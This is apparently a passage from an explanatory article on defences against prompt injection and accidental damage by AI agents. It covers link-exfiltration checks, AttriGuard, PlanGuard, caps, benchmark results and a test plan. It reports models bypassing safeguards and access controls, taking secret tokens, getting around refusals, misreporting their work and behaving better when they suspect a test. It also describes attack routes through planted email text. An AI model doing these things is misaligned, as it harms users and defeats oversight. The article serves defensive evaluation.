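A developer can also put the check at the point where information would leave the system. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes such safeguards for web addresses.

OpenAI designed Safe Url, a protection for ChatGPT, to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to pages and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and pages in Deep Research.

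The check uses what OpenAI already knows about public web pages. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain something the user said during the conversation. If a site asks OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to that site. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search link that would reveal that the user lives in London.

This would help the office assistant with the stranger's link. An address that contains terms from the contract wouldn't be on any public list, so the user would see the terms before the assistant sent them. Neither the assistant nor the user would have to identify the email as an attack first. But links in ordinary email often contain a code unique to the recipient, and those links wouldn't be on a public list either, so the user might get questions about many harmless newsletters.

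Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* argues that an attacker could still get small amounts of data past the check through a series of permitted addresses. Further limits, such as not letting an agent visit the same address twice in a session, would make this harder. OpenAI's developers also have to add the check to every feature that opens links, and some may not know about it. Safe Url doesn't cover payments, and outgoing mail would need its own check.

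### Tighter rules after reading outside text

Model Context Protocol suggests that a client could treat a session as tainted once a tool has returned untrusted content, and require more approvals from then on. A company could also block tools that contact outsiders in any session that has accessed private data. The client would apply these rules itself, so they would hold even if the model treated everything in an attacker's planted text as true.

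This limit helps most when an agent starts with trusted material. A programming agent could work freely on its user's own code and start asking for approval only after it opened a stranger's web page. The office assistant would benefit much less, because it starts every morning by reading mail from strangers. The rest of the session would then be tainted, and the user would get nearly all the questions that made the wider definition of "destructive" impractical.

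One way around this is to give the outside text to a separate helper agent. In the design from *Language-Based Agent Control*, the helper can keep using tools after it reads untrusted data, but the system restricts which calls it may make. This design is more flexible than CaMeL's, whose second model has no tools.

### Comparing an action with the user's request

Some systems let the agent read everything, then test whether each proposed action follows from the user's request. AttriGuard (He et al.) does this by running each step twice.

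1. The agent proposes a tool call after reading the outside text as usual.
2. Another model rewrites that text so that it keeps its facts but loses its force as an instruction. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report.
3. The agent chooses its next action again from the rewritten text, with the same record of earlier actions.
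4. If the same call appears, it goes ahead. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, a model judges whether the original call still serves the user's request. If the second run doesn't use that tool at all, the system blocks the call.

The idea behind the test is to measure how much the outside text controls the action. He and colleagues define this control effect as

log p(c) − log p₀(c),

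where p(c) is the chance of call c with the original text and p₀(c) is its chance when the text supplies only information. Suppose a stranger's email raises the chance that the assistant shares a folder from 1% to 60%. The effect is log(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1. For a payment the user requested, the chance might be 60% with the original text and 50% with the rewritten one, an effect of about 0.2. Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only tests whether the call survives the second run.

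None of the four standard kinds of attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo with any of four models. AttriGuard was much more useful than CaMeL, completing 67.4% of ordinary tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.3% with Llama. A task took about 32 seconds with Gemini, roughly three times as long as without a defence.

He and colleagues then tested it against an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked and could see its decisions. With up to 200 attempts per case, this attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini (6.6%) and 6 of 61 with Llama (9.8%). The attacker succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON, another defence that had stopped nearly all the standard attacks on Gemini.

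All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent open a particular website. The attacker presented the site as a source of further information, so visiting it looked like a sensible part of the user's task. A check for destructive actions would also allow the visit.

The test can also miss false facts, because the rewritten text keeps them. A false account number would appear in both runs, so the assistant would propose the same payment twice. He et al. also excluded cases where the user leaves a decision entirely to outside text, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Asking an assistant to deal with all the morning's mail comes close to that.

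*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) more directly compares the agent's tool calls with those the user's request should require. A separate planner that sees only the request lists the expected calls. PlanGuard blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is listed but the details of the call differ, another model decides whether the difference matters.

In 1,054 test cases, this reduced attack success from 72.8% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. Without the model that judges differences, the false alarm rate was 27% for one group of cases and 38% for the other, often because of trivial variations such as "last_week" and "lastweek". Gong and Deng told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's results, which made the success rate without the defence unusually high. They used a fixed set of attacks, so their 0% is weaker evidence about a determined attacker than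 AttriGuard's results are. The model that judges differences also reads the agent's reasoning, which planted text may have influenced.

With no defence in place, the agent followed 57% of the attacks that aimed at direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 89% of those that aimed at stealing data. Gong and Deng think the model was more cautious with tools that obviously do something serious than with tools that search email. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the distinction between destructive actions and actions an attacker can use.

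### Undo, delay and caps

The remaining measures let a harmful action happen but reduce the damage. Snapshots, which are saved copies of files, are the clearest example. If the storage service saves one every hour where the assistant can't change it, an attack at a random time destroys half an hour of work on average.

The tests of Caper, described earlier, are good evidence that restoring an earlier state can prevent most harm of this kind. But restoring can't undo a leak, and Caper's dangerous tasks all involved deleted or overwritten files, which it can repair.

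Delaying an action gives the user time to cancel it. The assistant might hold a payment until five o'clock, and by then the user may have noticed the strange account number. If she catches 60% of false payments, the expected loss from a false $400 payment falls to $160. A short delay also helps with outgoing mail, though she can't cancel a message once it is sent. Delays hardly work for opening links, because the assistant needs the page before it can continue.

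Caps, such as the refund limits mentioned earlier, reduce the damage even if nobody notices for a while. For payments to new accounts, the most an attacker can take is

daily limit × number of days until someone notices.

If an agent can spend at most $1,000 a day and its user reviews her payments once a week, an attacker can steal at most $7,000 between reviews. A limit on each payment alone would be much weaker, because the attacker could ask for many small payments.

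The limit also has to fit the possible loss. The vending machine's minimum price of $0.50 still allowed a loss of more than $99 on one item. A minimum based on the item's cost would have prevented most of that loss. But a tight cap on payments means the user has to approve every unusually large bill, even when it is genuine.

Disclosure has no comparable cap. A password may be only twelve characters long, so an assistant that can send even one short message can reveal it. Limiting the number of messages helps prevent bulk theft, but a single leaked sentence from a contract can damage a negotiation.

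### Which measures help against which harms

A few fixed limits would prevent much of the harm an attacker could do through the office assistant. Its developer could offer the sharing and deletion tools only when the user asks for them, allow payments only to saved accounts, and check links for information from the session. A daily cap would apply to payments to any new account the user approves. A stranger could still alter the amount of a genuine bill, within the cap, or mislead the user through a false summary. A reply to the wrong person could also reveal something private, unless the developer added a check on outgoing mail.

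| Measure | Deleted files | Misdirected payment | Disclosure | Access for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions for one task | prevented unless the task needs deletion | prevented unless the task includes paying | prevented if no permitted tool can send data out | prevented unless the task includes sharing |
| Rule of Two | prevented if the session can't change anything | prevented, unless the user copies in a false account number | prevented if the session can't contact outsiders | prevented if the session can't change anything |
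| CaMeL with data policies | no unplanned deletions | can stop a false account; a false amount may pass | depends on how well the labels fit the content | no unplanned sharing |
| Safe Url | no help | no help | covers links, apart from small leaks | no help |
| Approvals after reading outside text | depends on the user's answer | depends on the user's answer | depends on the user's answer | depends on the user's answer |
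| Comparison with the request | stops deletions the request doesn't support | may miss a false account number | may miss a link that looks useful | stops sharing the request doesn't support |
| Snapshots and trial runs | files can be restored | little help | no help | access can be removed, but not copies already made |
| Delayed execution | time to cancel | time to cancel | helps only before the data leaves | time to cancel |
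| Caps | fewer files lost | limited loss | little help | fewer people added |

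## Testing for accidents and for attacks

A developer who has put some of these limits in place still has to test whether they work. Accidents and attacks need different tests, so a single score isn't enough.

To test for accidents, the developer gives the agent ordinary work and reports how often something goes wrong. The mix of tasks should resemble what users ask for, so that this rate predicts how often things will go wrong for them. To test for attacks, a tester has to search for the input that does the most damage. The result depends on the tester's effort, the number of attempts and the attack goals tried.

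OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models perform differently on the two kinds of test. The first column below gives OpenAI's scores for avoiding damage to the user's data, where 1 is perfect. The second gives the average success rates TechRepublic reports for GPT-Red's attacks through outside content.

| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 3.77% |
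| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 2.94% |

The three models rank in the opposite order on resisting attacks. Sol, the largest, protected data best and was the easiest to attack. The differences between the attack success rates are small and may be partly due to chance. A weaker model may also try to follow a planted instruction and fail, which lowers its attack success rate even though its judgement is no better.

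### Accident tests

A user who tells a programming agent to "clean the folder" may not expect to lose unsaved work. In explaining why it trains its programming models to avoid destroying data, OpenAI gave that phrase as an example of a simple instruction that can hide a dangerous operation.

In the test behind the scores above, researchers give a model a difficult task and put the user's own changes and data in its way. A model that did nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both spares the data and does the task correctly. Sol scored 0.44 on this measure. So in 39% of the tasks, it left the data alone but didn't do the task correctly.

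GPT-5.5, the previous model, scored 0.88 for avoidance and 0.44 on the combined measure. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious but trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them, which may explain GPT-5.6's lower avoidance score. None of these scores is an accident rate for real users, because the test files were arranged to cause mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a related test, in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone. GPT-5.5 did significantly better than GPT-5.4 on it. But when OpenAI replayed samples of its staff's programming sessions, GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 did. Nearly all the problems in that sample were minor, but they suggest that a better test score doesn't always carry over to ordinary work.

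OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on a larger sample of ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had each model redo the last turn of the conversation. A language model simulated the tools' replies, and an automated monitor graded the results. The monitor gave serious flags to actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%).

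OpenAI published four of Astra's flagged cases, and none involved deleting anything. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. It changed a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code, bypassed an access control to add test users, and gave a scheduled agent more permissions than the job needed. A test that counted only lost data would have missed all four, though four selected cases don't show what the other thirty were like.

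A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra's advantage stayed about the same.

OpenAI also tests its models in simulated workplaces with mail, a web browser and sales software. The tasks are harder than usual, with ambiguous instructions, similar files and complicated permissions, but every task has a safe solution. The table gives the percentage of runs that had each unwanted outcome, with and without a written policy on when the model should ask the user for approval. By default, users get the model with the policy.

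| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Private data sent out | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

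With the policy, Sol still made an unauthorised transaction in 7.4% of runs and Astra in 4.3%, although both models look perfectly safe in the first row. So even when ambiguity is the only problem, a model can avoid destructive actions and still cause other harm.

The result also depends heavily on which cases are tested. In a separate test of whether models ask before they act, Sol scored a nearly perfect 0.98 for financial transactions, though it looked rather careless in the simulated workplaces.

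An average can also hide a rare disaster. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it had full access and no sandbox. While trying to change a setting for temporary files, it wiped the user's home directory. A handful of cases would hardly change an average over many thousands of sessions, but each user may have lost years of work. Developers should therefore report the worst outcome of an accident test alongside the average.

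### Prompt injection results in system cards

A good result against attackers doesn't guarantee few accidents either. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result of any model so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal states indicates that it recognised them as transgressions at the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims fewer hard-to-reverse actions and more resistance to prompt injection as separate improvements.

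Older tests often used attacks that would do little harm if they succeeded. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex scored 0.98 for ignoring prompt injections while programming. The examples OpenAI listed were attempts to make the agent stop its task or print a set word. An agent that ignores those might still upload a password, so a developer can't learn much about the risk of theft from the score.

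The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of attacks matters.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | How the test counts success | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| known attacks through connected apps | one fixed set | 0.0% |
| stronger versions aimed at search and function calls | one fixed set | 9.0% |
| attacks written by GPT-Red | average over attempts | 3.77% |
| 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan | at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |

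Someone could honestly quote any of these figures as Sol's rate. The outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned gives another rate, 19.03%, and the near targets in NTBench give more. OpenAI has since retired the first two tests because recent models do too well on them.

GPT-6 Astra resisted attacks much better than Sol. GPT-Red's success rate was 3.77% against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an eighteenfold reduction. The improvement was smaller on Gray Swan's attacks, where the rate of success within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

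The difference is partly due to the two tests counting attempts differently. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, GPT-Red's rates over 15 attempts would be 44% for Sol and 3% for Astra. By this rough measure, GPT-Red was a stronger attacker than Gray Swan's collection against Sol but a weaker one against Astra.

The most likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the same kind as GPT-Red. The two tests also use different scenarios, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, the 8.5% seems a better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

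Another OpenAI test involves no destruction. Agents doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with planted instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol (a cheaper relative of Astra) 11% of the time, and Astra never.

### What zero successes can show

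A zero looks conclusive, but what it shows depends on the number of trials. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and n independent attempts all fail. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and log(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A developer who sees no successes in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

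In the outside evaluation described earlier, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the bound for each model would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the evaluators made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result. If all ten always did, there would be only 72 independent trials and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

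As calculated earlier, the success rate has to be below about 0.001% to keep the risk from a thousand emails under 1%. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes.

OpenAI gives the results of its workplace tests as percentages, without the number of runs, so readers can't work out an upper bound from the 0.0% for destructive actions. The bound might be 0.1% or 3%, depending on how many runs there were.

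The larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the bound is 0.03%, but that figure assumes that future attacks will come from the same source as the test cases. An attacker has good reason to try a kind of attack that the testers left out.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its own rules). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human effort, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

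The original figures could all have been accurate, since they came from tests against attackers who hadn't studied the defence. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power, and some of their methods required access to a model's internals, which few people who send planted emails would have. But their results made it hard to accept a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks as evidence that a defence is strong.

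Test results depend on the attacker's effort, even when the scenarios stay the same. On one set of prompt injection scenarios, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84%, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. A company that had tested only with the human attackers would have believed that GPT-5.1 was safe in most of the scenarios.

Some defences still look useful under adaptive tests. A developer comparing AttriGuard and MELON on the standard attacks would have ranked them about equal, but the adaptive test described earlier showed that AttriGuard was far stronger.

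Even an adaptive test shows only the minimum an attacker could achieve, since someone with more time or a better idea may outdo the tester. Its result means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the tester had, what they knew about the defence, and whether they could see why an attempt failed.

### A test plan for the office assistant

It is better for the assistant's developer to base tests on what the user could lose than on the list of tools, because several tools can lead to the same loss. For example, a contract's terms can leak through a link, a reply or a shared folder.

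| Harmful outcome | Test without an attacker | Aim of the planted text | Where to look for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a document she needs is gone | she asks for old contracts to be cleared out, and some current ones have similar names | get a current contract deleted | the files and their backups |
| a payment is wrong | two suppliers have similar names | change the account or the amount | the payment list |
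| an outsider learns a contract's terms | a client asks a question that her private notes answer | get the terms to the attacker by any route | everything that leaves the test system |
| an outsider can open her files | a colleague and a client share a first name | get the attacker onto the sharing list | the sharing list |
| she acts on a false summary | one message corrects an earlier one | misreport what she owes | the summary, next to the messages |

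Only the first outcome destroys anything. All the tests should run on simulated accounts, so that no real money or data moves.

The last column matters because the assistant's own report isn't reliable evidence. In a separate OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol falsely reported what it did during programming tasks about four times as often as Astra. The developer should check the simulated bank account instead of asking the assistant whom it paid.

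For every run, the developer records whether the check applied, whether harm followed and whether the user's legitimate work got done.

| Check applied? | Harm followed? | Work done? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | a missed harmful action that the user may not notice |
| no | yes | no | a missed harmful action, with a failed task that may alert her |
| yes | yes | either | someone approved the action, or the assistant found another way |
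| yes | no | yes | the check did no damage to the task and may have prevented harm |
| yes | no | no | the check may have prevented harm, but the user lost the work |
| no | no | yes | an ordinary success |
| no | no | no | the assistant failed or refused, which a harm score alone would count as safe |

The test should continue after the check blocks an action, because the agent may try to get around the block. In one OpenAI test, which starts just after an automated reviewer has refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the work environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations.

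Testing a check that uses approval prompts requires a simulated user to answer them. The developer could run each case twice, once with a user who answers correctly based on what the prompt says and once with a user who always approves. If only the second run causes harm, the check works but depends entirely on the user's attention. If both runs cause harm, either no prompt appeared for the harmful action or the prompt left out information the user needed.

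Running the same task with and without planted text separates the errors an attacker causes from the assistant's own mistakes. If 2% of payments go wrong without an attacker and 9% with one, the planted text accounts for about seven percentage points. A developer who saw only the 9% might blame the attacker for errors that similar supplier names would have caused anyway.

To test for accidents, 300 varied tasks per outcome would be a reasonable start. If none of them ended in harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 1% for tasks of that kind. Running the same task 300 times would show much less. The sample should match the user's real mix of work, with deliberately confusing cases counted separately. Otherwise, the average won't predict how often accidents happen in real use.

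To test for attacks, the tester should know how the check works and get a fixed number of emails, such as 100 per outcome, with permission to revise each one after it fails. The developer should report the attacker's highest success rate for any single outcome as well as the average, because an attacker who succeeds in 15% of payment cases and never with the other four outcomes averages only 3%.

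Once the developer has fixed the failures, the same attacks are no longer a fair test, because the fixes were designed to stop them. Testers should withhold some attacks from the developer until the end, as Apollo Research did when it tested Claude Code's reviewer. They also have to repeat the whole test plan whenever the model changes or the user connects a new account.
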